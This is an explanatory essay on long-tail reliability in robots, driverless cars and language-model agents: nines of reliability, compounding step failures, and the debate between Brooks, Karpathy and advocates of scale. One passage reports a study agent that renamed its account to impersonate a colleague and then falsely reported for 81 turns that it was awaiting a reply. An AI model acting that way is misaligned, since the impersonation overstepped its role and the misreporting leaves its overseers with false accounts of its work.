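# Long-tail reliability: from robot demonstrations to dependable deployment, and whether the lesson applies to language-model agents

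## Nines, rare failures and what a demonstration shows

Reliability is how often, or for how long, a system does its task without failing or needing rescue. The long-tail problem is that once a robot or program works most of the time, its remaining failures come from many different situations, each of them rare. Many roboticists hold that eliminating these failures takes most of the work, so a robot that succeeds nine times in ten in a demonstration may still be years from becoming a product. Others expect larger models and more data to speed up this work, or would put robots to work early and let them improve on the job. The same dispute now applies to AI agents that write software and do office work.

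### Counting failures

The usual measure of a robot's reliability is its success rate, the fraction of attempts at a task that succeed. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robot learning, typically uses 20 attempts per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. With 10 attempts, the measured rate can be 90% or 100% but nothing in between. The paper counts an attempt as a success if the goal condition holds at any moment during it, so a robot that sets a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off would still be scored as successful.

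Percentages bunch together near the top of the scale, so engineers count nines instead. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three and 99.99% is four, and each further nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. (For a success rate p the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), which puts 99.5% at about 2.3.)

A warehouse robot that makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift fails 100 times at a 90% success rate, or about once every five minutes, so somebody has to stand next to it. At 99% it fails 10 times per shift, and at 99.9% once. At 99.99% it fails once in ten shifts, or once a fortnight on a five-day week, and one person could look after a whole hall of such robots. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99.99%, just under ten percentage points, cuts failures by a factor of 1,000.

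A robot's measured success rate depends on how testers count interventions, the moments when a person has to correct, restart or take over from the machine. Roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, describes how Waymo's driverless taxis rely on gig workers to shut car doors that somebody left open. Suppose a warehouse robot working alone would fail 100 of 1,000 picks, but a worker straightens the box before 90 of those and nobody records the help. The log then shows 99% success, although the robot alone would manage only 90%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average also leaves out how bad the failures are, because it treats a formatting slip and a deleted file alike.

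### Where the remaining failures come from

Many newer robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and other readings into movements. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described a laundry-folding policy in an interview with The Peterman Post, titled *Sergey Levine*. The robot pulled two shirts out of the hamper at once, and Levine assumed the attempt was over. Then it untangled them, put one back and folded the other. Levine says that, with some detective work, this behavior can be traced to a piece of training data. A policy that learns from examples may handle a surprise well if its training data included something similar, but there is less reason for confidence if it didn't.

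An open environment is a setting whose objects, people and events the builder has not fixed in advance, so a robot working there will meet surprises. A family kitchen is an example, unlike a welding station on a car assembly line. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) compared policies on the same tasks and layouts with and without a mirror in the scene, and found that even this common household object can make the policies fail.

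A mirror is one example from the long tail, the many different situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. Suppose the warehouse robot has reached 99%, and its ten failures a shift come from a hundred different causes, each of which occurs once in 10,000 picks. Fixing one cause raises the success rate only to 99.01%. To reach 99.9%, the team has to fix ninety, and each appears, on average, only once in ten shifts. But if a single cause, perhaps shiny packaging, accounted for nine of the ten failures, fixing it would be enough to reach 99.9%.

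So the difficulty of the later nines depends on the shape of the tail, which can't be worked out by arithmetic alone. Brooks argues in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that unless builders carefully constrain how they deploy a system, there is always a tail of special cases that takes decades to discover and fix.

### Tasks with many steps

Most useful jobs take more than one step, and small failure rates add up. If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

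pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Reliability engineers have long multiplied success rates this way for components in series, and they call the rule Lusser's law.

| Success per step | Failures in 1,000 single picks | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
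| 90% | 100 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 99% | 6,932 |

For a hundred-step job to work 99 times in 100, each step has to work 9,999 times in 10,000. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing in VentureBeat, calculates that a company running a ten-step workflow ten times a day gets an interruption about once a day if each step is 99% reliable, and about once every three months if each step is 99.99% reliable.

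People usually quote the formula as a warning, but it also shows that small gains in per-step reliability can make much longer tasks feasible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a task can be before success falls to some level s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H = ln s / ln p. The last column of the table gives H for s = 0.5, which grows about tenfold with each nine after the first. A gain from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the task that can be completed half the time from 69 steps to 693.

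The formula often comes up in arguments about language-model agents. These agents are language models that use software tools over many steps to finish a task, such as booking a flight by searching, comparing fares and paying. People use the term "agent" in different ways. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted that Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, means something closer to an employee or an intern.

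### Two assumptions behind the formula

The calculation uses the same p for every step only for convenience; if steps differ, their separate probabilities can be multiplied instead. It also assumes that steps fail independently and that neither a person nor the machine repairs errors, and real systems break both of these assumptions.

The 37% success rate for a job of 100 steps at 99% each assumes that the steps fail independently. If they all succeed or fail together, as they might if they all depended on one login, the job succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are spread out so that every run has exactly one, the job never succeeds. Unless the failures are unrelated, there is no particular reason to expect 37% rather than some other rate between these extremes.

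*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests the independence assumption on chains of up to 20 connected software tasks, such as refreshing an expired login or fixing a rejected request. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when given them one at a time. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap is probably due to the grading, which checked only the last task and the earlier ones that later work depended on. The rest seems to arise because a model that handles the early tasks in a given setting tends to handle the later ones too.

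Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's own earlier answers and found that new mistakes became more likely, although models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The early mistake had already determined the outcome of those 81 turns, so they should not be counted as separate chances to fail.

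Recovering from errors matters at least as much as avoiding them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which an agent has a 3% chance at each step of entering an error state, and each step spent in that state carries a 5% chance of permanent failure. If the agent can't recover, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance at each step of leaving the error state, about six in ten survive, even though the chance of entering it is still 3%. The figures are invented, but they show why predictions of a long task's outcome based only on errors per step can be badly wrong.

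In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that errors compound as a language model writes. If each token (the fragment of text a model writes in one step) has a 1% chance of error, a 100-token answer is correct only 37% of the time, and the chance falls toward zero as answers get longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) counters that errors concentrate in a small fraction of key tokens, that models often correct themselves midway, and that they do produce coherent multi-page outputs. This rules out the formula as a hard limit but doesn't establish how often long tasks go wrong.

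Existing test results also do not show how the risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need for the work, the continuous version of pⁿ. Under this model, every agent has a half-life, the task length it completes half the time, and the length it completes 80% of the time is about a third of that. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results from many different tasks cannot show this either. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early. The tasks still running are then the easier ones, so the average risk appears to fall even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task would distinguish between the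 two explanations.

### Three claims that people run together

A demonstration shows, live or on video, that a system can do a task under conditions its makers chose. An example is a clip of the warehouse robot making ten clean picks in a row. By the formula, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time needs about three takes on average to produce such a clip, and one that succeeds 80% of the time needs about nine. At 99% or 99.99%, the first take will nearly always work. The clip proves that the robot can make the picks, but a viewer who does not know the number of takes learns very little about how often it succeeds.

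The least disputed claim is that demonstrations overstate capability. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks complains about graduate students who help the robot through its demonstration, and about videos that are sped up or show a robot secretly controlled by a person. Levine is far more hopeful about robots, but agrees that a demonstration alone usually does not show how widely a skill generalizes, because judging that takes many trials.

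A person can accept the point about videos without accepting the claim that the later nines take most of the effort. Brooks allows ten years for each nine after the third. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that every nine takes the same amount of work, which would mean a 90% demonstration takes a quarter of the work needed to reach 99.99%. Levine sees a quicker route, and told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that robots can start on narrow jobs where mistakes are correctable and improve through use.

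Another claim is that both lessons hold beyond robots. Karpathy extends the rule about nines to production software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. Patel objects that errors on the road have worse consequences than most errors in code, and that today's models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving teams had to build themselves.

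## The roboticists' case that the last nines take most of the work

Rodney Brooks argues in his third law of robotics that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its first laboratory demonstrations before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine of reliability. On that schedule, a robot that first folded shirts in a laboratory in 2025 would reach 99.9% in 2035 at the earliest, and 99.99% in 2045.

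Brooks has worked on robots for almost five decades, in universities and in companies. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) says he ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His later companies were Rethink Robotics, which sold factory robots, and Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

### Why Brooks allows decades

A customer's robot has to work without graduate students on hand to help, even on the 8,354th attempt, when the object sits a little differently or somebody walks past. Brooks has rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot within ten years of its first lab demonstration. Builders need that time to learn how well a method works and where it fails. After launch, they need many more years to find the failures they missed and redesign the product to keep them from recurring.

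Brooks's other two laws help explain why customers want so many nines. One is that people expect a robot to do what its appearance suggests it can. A Roomba, a flat disk, looks able only to clean floors, but a humanoid looks able to do whatever a person does, so its owner will probably be disappointed by every chore it can't manage. The other is that robots must not take away people's agency, especially when the robots fail. Brooks describes driverless cars that drove into fire scenes and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses, where firefighters could neither move them nor communicate with them.

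Brooks supports his claim that deployment takes decades mostly with cases. His 2025 slides cover the techniques in Robust.AI's warehouse robot, Carter. Planning a path across a map matured about 20 years ago, steering around moving obstacles within the last ten years, and building maps from camera images only within the last three. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls contributing 40 years ago to a field that took thirty years to start becoming practical and is now central to drones and farm robots. A young company can still move quickly if it builds on techniques that others have already brought to maturity. Brooks co-founded Robust.AI in 2019, and Heater's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots* reports that the company has deployed its 100th Carter.

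### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy came to a similar view through self-driving cars. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he recalls riding around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. He later spent five years at Tesla, where he loosely estimates the team gained two or three nines of reliability. He calls this process a march of nines, in which each nine takes the same amount of work.

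Brooks had nearly the same experience. In 2012, a predecessor of today's Waymo cars drove him onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. Brooks says that in the summer of 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco left him somewhere other than his house, even though he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

If each nine takes the same amount of work, preventing each failure takes more work as reliability rises. In 1,000 attempts, going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 90 failures, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only nine. A team that has reached 99% may therefore work for years on improvements that a casual observer would not notice.

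Karpathy limits the claim to jobs where failure has serious consequences, and accepts that many jobs aren't like that. Where the claim applies, people with very different forecasts agree with him that the long tail is hard. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, is far more optimistic about robots than Brooks is. Teslarati reports that when Nvidia announced its Alpamayo driving system, Musk predicted that Nvidia would find it easy to reach 99% and then "super hard to solve the long tail of the distribution."

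### Contact, people and unrelated causes

Brooks blames much of the delay on physical contact. He says newcomers think robotics is about specifying motions, when the real problem is deciding what forces to apply and when. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, points out that a grasp depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic variations in a surface, which are extremely difficult to measure (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, 2025). An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. So a method may work on a thousand glasses and then fail on one that looks the same to the camera.

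Humanoid robots still have trouble with stairs and doors. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked two veterans of the field whether their flagship robots could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably," and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved. The robots can probably manage a particular staircase or door, but handling all of them is still difficult.

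Part of the reason is that today's policies mostly learn where to put the robot's limbs. Kuindersma says the videos and human demonstrations used for training lack many of the signals a robot would need to control force intelligently. Moving slowly helps, which is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves smoothly across a floor but handles auto parts very slowly. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, says her team has been surprised by how much robots can do with position control alone. Kuindersma also acknowledges that some useful tasks don't need force control. But neither expects such workarounds to produce a robot that can handle everything in a home.

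Cars are supposed to avoid touching anything, so contact can't explain Karpathy's experience. The trouble on the road comes from people and unusual circumstances. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 that turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked intersections. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages, so Waymo's engineers had to return to a rare case they had already dealt with.

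Other failures are unrelated to power cuts. Delivery robots, for example, have trouble with clean glass, which is harder to see than a dirty surface. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says that millions of things can go wrong and that developers find them very hard to predict. Brooks and Karpathy expect the work to be slow mainly because a fix for one problem, such as glass, does nothing for another, such as dark traffic lights.

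### Reports from working robots

People who run commercial robots mostly confirm that customers want several nines, but their reports about their own machines are more mixed. Pras Velagapudi is chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, whose humanoid, Digit, handles materials in warehouses and factories. He says in Tech Briefs' *From Simulation to Shop Floor* (July 2026) that logistics and manufacturing customers often view a 99% success rate as a failure, because people must step in so often that the robot no longer pays for itself.

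Velagapudi's account of the daily work fits Karpathy's description of patching one pocket of behavior after another. Agility tracks how Digit recovers from broken containers and slippery floors, and builds replicas of customers' sites in its own offices to recreate situations from years of robot logs. Digit needs this work even though it still operates in a guarded cell, away from people. He expects general-purpose humanoids in homes to take many more years, because furniture gets moved and children and pets rarely act predictably.

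Starship Technologies has far more exposure, meaning time in operation during which failures can appear. Its fleet of over 2,700 small delivery robots has completed more than 10 million deliveries, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 158* (2026). The fleet crosses roads 100,000 times a day, according to TBPN Digest's *Starship's Ahti Heinla* (2025). At 99.99% reliability per crossing, ten crossings would go wrong every day. Heinla, the chief executive, says Starship combines conventional code, neural networks and remote human help, instead of giving the whole job to one learned model, because of the burden of proving safety at that volume.

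Goldberg's numbers, by contrast, suggest that a robot can be useful without many nines. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Over four years they have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 robot-years of data. If those are years of round-the-clock operation, each machine handles roughly 500 packages an hour, and three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%. That is little better than two nines, but the machines are still useful, presumably because a dropped package is usually easy to pick up.

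Goldberg only partly disagrees with Brooks. He thinks robots reliable enough to sell today depend on conventional engineering, because engineers can test and repair one module at a time. But he expects models that learn everything from data to overtake conventional engineering eventually, and wants working robots to collect that data. Russ Tedrake, an MIT roboticist, told Quanta Magazine he is hopeful because today's hardware is very capable when a person controls it remotely. This suggests that better control software could achieve a lot without new hands or motors.

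Brooks also runs robots, at Robust.AI. He told Heater that a company hasn't really deployed anything until customers phone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to ask what is going on, and that Robust.AI has had one such call. In a July 2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he adds that Robust.AI has no remote operators and that its robots "just work." But anyone nearby can grab one of its Carter robots and redirect it. Some of those grabs may be interventions, and Brooks doesn't say how many there are.

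### How well the two rules hold up

Brooks and Karpathy agree about the direction but not the speed. If Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, each took 20 to 30 months on average. Karpathy does not offer this as a general rate, but applying it to a system that starts at a 90% demonstration gives a very different schedule from Brooks's.

| Target success rate | Brooks's third law | Karpathy's pace at Tesla, extended |
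|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | At least 10 years | 3 to 5 years |
| 99.99% | At least 20 years | 5 to 8 years |
| 99.999% | At least 30 years | 7 to 10 years |

Karpathy and Brooks differ partly because they measure different things. Karpathy's rule describes a fixed amount of work, which a company can finish sooner if it hires more engineers or finds better tools. Brooks counts calendar years, including the time it takes to make the technology cheap.

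Neither of them has published a curve of failures against effort, and Karpathy isn't sure whether Tesla gained two nines or three. *The March of Nines*, an essay on Kevin Kelly's technology blog The Technium, calls equal work per nine "workplace folklore" and reports that some technologists think each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. Under that version, the step from 99.9% to 99.99% would take 90% of the total work needed to reach 99.99%, compared with 25% under Karpathy's. Both versions fit the experience of people who found the later stages hard.

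A long tail of failure causes doesn't prove that each extra nine takes at least as much work as the one before, either. The warehouse robot with a hundred equally common causes of failure needed ninety fixes to reach 99.9%, but it would need only nine more to reach 99.99%. For the work to stay level or rise, the remaining causes must keep getting rarer or harder to fix. Real robots may well behave this way, but somebody would have to measure it.

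Brooks's schedule also depends on the starting year. A truck at Carnegie Mellon drove itself in 1986, Brooks heard a talk about a self-driving car near Munich in 1987, and he took his own ride in 2012. By 2026, Waymo's technology could be said to have had 40 years, counting from 1986, or 14, counting from 2012. The schedule also depends on whether reliability is measured per mile or per trip. Kelly notes that human drivers cause a fatal collision about once in 100 million miles, which is eight nines per mile but seven per ten-mile trip. Taking ten more years to cut failures tenfold means the same thing in either unit, but the meaning of 99.9% after the first ten years depends on the unit.

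A fast success would be better evidence against the third law than a slow one, because the law sets only a minimum time. Many of Brooks's dated forecasts are also minimums, in the form "no earlier than" a given year, so a delay cannot prove them wrong. In January 2026 he judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well and had been a little too optimistic overall. He also admits that he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. When a reader suggested in August 2026 that technology cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that everybody in his historical examples had also mistakenly thought that this time was different. He offered no measurements of whether the cycles have changed.

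Brooks also has a commercial interest. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* mentions investors who asked why his company, Robust.AI, bothers with wheels when they expect humanoids to take over most jobs soon. But Agility, which sells a humanoid, also describes a large gap between demonstrations and what customers need.

iRobot's record supports a narrower conclusion than its size suggests. The company has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, about as open an environment as there is. But the Roomba's round body lets it turn in place without hitting anything new, its low profile fits under kitchen cabinets, and it never has to climb a step or pick anything up. The designers avoided most of the long tail by choosing a task that left it out. So the Roomba shows that a robot can succeed in ordinary homes, and offers little guidance on how long a robot that does many chores would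 take.

### Robots now on trial

Brooks's and Karpathy's rules imply different dates for 99.9% reliability in a humanoid that Xiaomi tested on its electric-car assembly line in Beijing. Live in the Future reports that in March 2026 the robot worked unaided for three hours at a station for installing nuts, kept up with a line that builds a car every 76 seconds, and succeeded 90.2% of the time. At that rate, it would fail about 37 times in an eight-hour shift. At Karpathy's Tesla pace, the robot would reach 99.9% between 2029 and 2031. Under Brooks's third law, it would get there in 2036 at the earliest. If Xiaomi or a competitor publishes a 99.9% rate at such a station by 2031, with every intervention counted, Brooks's schedule will have been too slow for at least one factory task.

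Brooks's forecasts for homes and general dexterity are gloomier. He predicts that the hands of deployed robots will remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would go on sale no earlier than 2030, and at an affordable price no earlier than 2035. By July 2026 he thought even those dates might be too early, because nobody had shown such a robot in a laboratory.

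Musk expects something very different, and Tesla plans to start selling its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). Brooks's law concerns how well a robot works once somebody owns it, so a sale by that date would not refute him. To refute him, Optimus would have to finish ordinary chores in buyers' homes thousands of times without anyone stepping in. Velagapudi thinks people will trust humanoids at home only after seeing them reach nearly 100% reliability in factories and shops.

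## Two replies from within robotics: scale, and deployment before full reliability

Some roboticists accept that the long tail is real but still expect useful robots much sooner than Brooks does. Companies such as Physical Intelligence and Generalist build robot foundation models, large policies that learn from varied data and then adapt to many robots and tasks. They expect these models to handle most rare situations without a separate fix for each. Ken Goldberg and the operators of several robot fleets prefer to avoid most of the tail at first by putting imperfect robots to work on limited jobs, with people on call. They use the income and recorded failures to improve the robots.

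### One model instead of many patches

Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence thinks robotics progressed slowly because of the methods people used. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he describes engineers who tried to write code for every case a robot might face and found there were too many. They then divided the job into perception, planning and control, and later trained each part on data. Hausman says these systems failed where one part passed its output to the next, for example when the perception software gave the planner an object's position. Physical Intelligence now trains a single network that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements.

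If engineers spent most of the time behind each past nine of reliability fixing faults by hand, that history is a poor guide to how long a method that doesn't need those fixes will take. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, makes this argument in an article from Physical Intelligence (2026), whose models it uses. Packing involves a long tail of odd items and floppy wrapping, and Ultra says the models improve with "data scale rather than engineering hours." A team that fixes the warehouse robot's hundred equally rare faults one at a time has to fix ninety to gain a nine, but a better-trained model might make all hundred less frequent at once.

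Tesla makes a similar case about driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI software, contrasts Tesla's single network with rivals' separate modules and says the single network can learn subtle value judgments (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). For example, it would be hard to write a rule for how much room to give a cyclist when a truck is coming the other way.

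The models also have knowledge that did not come from robot data. In the interview with Patel, Sergey Levine gives the example of a sign warning of a slippery floor. No self-driving car in 2009 could have worked out what might happen next, but a model that has learned from internet text and images can make a reasonable guess. Levine also argues that models can combine things they learned separately. A language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet that dictionaries use for pronunciation, although it has surely never seen a recipe written that way. A robot that combined movements as freely wouldn't need an example of every rare situation. Levine's median estimate for when a robot will be able to run a household by itself is 2030. Brooks did not expect a robot that could even get around most American homes before that year.

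It is less clear whether repairs are becoming unnecessary. Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg describes a coffee robot that pressed the grounds so hard it nearly lifted itself off the table. Between 30 and 50 corrections from people fixed the problem, but they did not improve the robot's box folding. Failures still need separate repairs, though each repair takes much less work. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company's general π0.7 model matches earlier specialist versions at laundry, espresso and boxes, which suggests that one model can hold many such skills.

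### Trying again after a slip

A robot that notices a slip and tries again can get by with a less reliable first attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time reaches 99% with one retry and 99.9% with two, using the same policy. Driving rarely allows a second try, which is part of Levine's case that household robots needn't take as long to deploy as self-driving cars.

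The attempts are often not independent, though. After a shipment of badly perforated cardboard arrived, Physical Intelligence's box-building robot began putting two sheets on the table at once. A robot that repeats the same grasp on stuck sheets will probably pick up both again, so its second attempt has to be different. Generalist makes such improvisation central to its GEN-1 model. When something knocks a washer out of position in the robot's grip, the robot may put it down and grasp it again, wedge it partly into its slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake has seen robots that core and slice apples begin to recover from errors as their training data grew. Engineers used to program such recoveries by hand.

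To retry, the robot must also know that something went wrong. On the podcast Automated, Levine gives the example of a robot that drops a clean plate on the floor and has to understand that the plate needs washing again. The program's summary lists that kind of common sense among the biggest unsolved problems in the field.

Hausman adds that many tasks don't need many nines. He considers 95% fine for laundry, where a badly folded shirt is a minor nuisance. Karpathy would probably agree, since he limits his rule to jobs where failure has serious consequences. Hausman also accepts the roboticists' complaint about demonstrations. Springenberg says many applications have a very long tail that his team doesn't yet know how to solve completely.

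### What a nine might cost in data

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the scale argument a formula. After training on an amount of data D, a model's error on a task is roughly

L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

where D꜀ and α are constants that the company fits to its measurements. L is the error in predicting the next movement in recorded data. Generalist can therefore estimate how much data it needs for a given level of error before it collects any.

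Under the same formula, steady improvement with data is compatible with a very long wait for each nine. Cutting L tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times as much data. If the failure rate fell along the same curve, each nine would need ten times the data if α were 1, a hundred times if it were 1/2, and a thousand times if it were 1/3. A company that doubled its data every year would then wait 3.3, 6.6 or 10 years per nine, and the last of these matches Brooks's schedule.

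But the failure rate may not follow that curve. A slightly more precise movement might stop a robot from dropping anything, or it might have no effect on the rare failures. Generalist reports that average success on its test tasks rose from 64% to 99% in five months, but it changed its algorithms as well as adding data. Mobileye, which sells rival driving technology, argues in *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* that learning slows down for rare cases, because each one appears only a handful of times and a recording shows only one of several reasonable responses.

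Hausman doesn't think more of the same data will be enough either. On the three tasks his team studied, performance leveled off until the robots began learning from their own attempts. Levine says nobody yet knows which kinds of data produce robustness rather than more skills.

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) worries that robots have too little training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of covered about one year. Three months later, the company Generalist had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and was adding more than a year's worth every week. At that pace it would still need about 1,700 years to match Goldberg's figure, although the company says collection is speeding up. Much of its data also comes from people wearing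 sensors, whereas Goldberg wants video paired with a robot's own motor commands.

Goldberg's comparison assumes that robots need as much experience as language models, which Levine considers plausible but unproven. Levine would rather ask how much data a robot needs before it can do useful work and collect the rest itself. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favor separate modules also expects data to solve robotics "eventually," with robots gathering more of it on their own.

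### A dependable service from an unreliable machine

Goldberg proposes starting with a job such as driving or parcel sorting, where the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same. Conventional engineering and human helpers keep the robot in service, and the company uses the robot's data to add related skills. Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them, and Waymo's cars learned to merge onto highways.

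This can work because customers judge the whole service, including the people behind it. Let f be the share of jobs that the machine would fail alone, d the share of those failures that it recognizes in time to ask for help, and h the share of requests that helpers resolve. The service then fails on a share

f(1 − dh)

of its jobs. The warehouse robot at 99% would fail ten picks a shift. If it flags nine of them and a helper resolves all nine, the service reaches 99.9%. For 99.99%, it would have to flag 99 in every 100. The robot itself can stay at two nines, but it then needs two nines at recognizing its own trouble.

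Larger models could help with that. Physical Intelligence trained a model to predict whether an attempt will succeed, and Springenberg says it predicted a problem with a badly angled coffee filter holder 30 or 40 steps ahead, before he could see it. Data from other tasks improved the predictions. The company uses them for training, and a robot could presumably also use them to decide when to call for help.

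A company can also reduce f by choosing a narrow operating domain (the stated conditions in which a system may work). Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the company's first commercial driverless service opened in 2020 in Chandler, Arizona, a place of medium to low complexity, with freeways and snow left for later.

Early deployment also reveals failures that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, an engineer writing a simulator would probably have given the box-building robot clean, separate sheets of cardboard.

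Brooks agrees with much of this. In *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots*, he advises companies to deploy their robots and then let them learn from what they see at work. But he warns against asking customers to rebuild their sites, because the delay and expense make the robot harder to sell. The argument for early deployment is also compatible with his timetable, since a robot could earn money for 20 years while it slowly gains the nines he describes.

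### General first or narrow first

In practice the two approaches overlap. Hausman expects working robots to become by far the largest source of training data, and Ultra's remote staff step in when its robots need help with live customer orders. Ultra's robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

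Hausman and Goldberg disagree about whether to build a general model before a business. Hausman says robotics startups often begin with a grand vision, pick one application, cut corners to make it work, and end up as companies that only move boxes in warehouses. He wants the model to be as general as possible before Physical Intelligence settles on a business. Goldberg doubts that the public and investors will wait that long.

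Waymo's history partly supports both replies. The company learned how to run a service around the clock in Chandler, but the system it used there didn't simply grow into the current one. For the next generation, Waymo collected data across the United States and relied much more heavily on AI, whereas the old system had used many small models. Waymo took about eight years after its first driverless operation to reach four cities with public riders, but in early 2026 it opened four in one day. Much of what it had learned evidently carried over between cities, as advocates of scale would expect.

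Yet Waymo argues that scale alone is not enough. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favors fewer, larger models, with a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Dolgov says a plain network that turns images into a path drives very well in normal conditions but falls orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that this conclusion suits the company with the longest head start, and considers the debate unsettled. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who has no robotaxis to promote, similarly worries that robots may work "until they suddenly don't" if they are built without explicit models of the physical world.

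Waymo and Tesla also disagree about what supervised driving can teach. According to Electrek, Tesla learns from millions of cars whose owners supervise and catch mistakes. Waymo calls improving such driver-assistance systems toward full autonomy a "false summit." A driver who brakes early prevents a crash, but engineers then can't see whether the car would have braked by itself. Physical Intelligence avoids this problem by letting the robot make a mistake before a person takes over and shows it how to recover, which is much easier to allow when the robot is handling laundry than when it is driving in traffic.

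### Results that would change the argument

In a 2026 talk quoted in DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026), Dolgov said that weak sensors lead to a safety curve that "flattens out way too early." He was criticizing cars that rely on cameras alone, but a company could test training data the same way, by keeping the sensors and operating domain fixed and plotting failures against the amount of data. If the data grew tenfold and failures leveled off above what customers accept, that would count against relying on scale, because more of the same data would not remove the tail. Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" can't settle the matter, partly because Tesla decides which incidents are notable.

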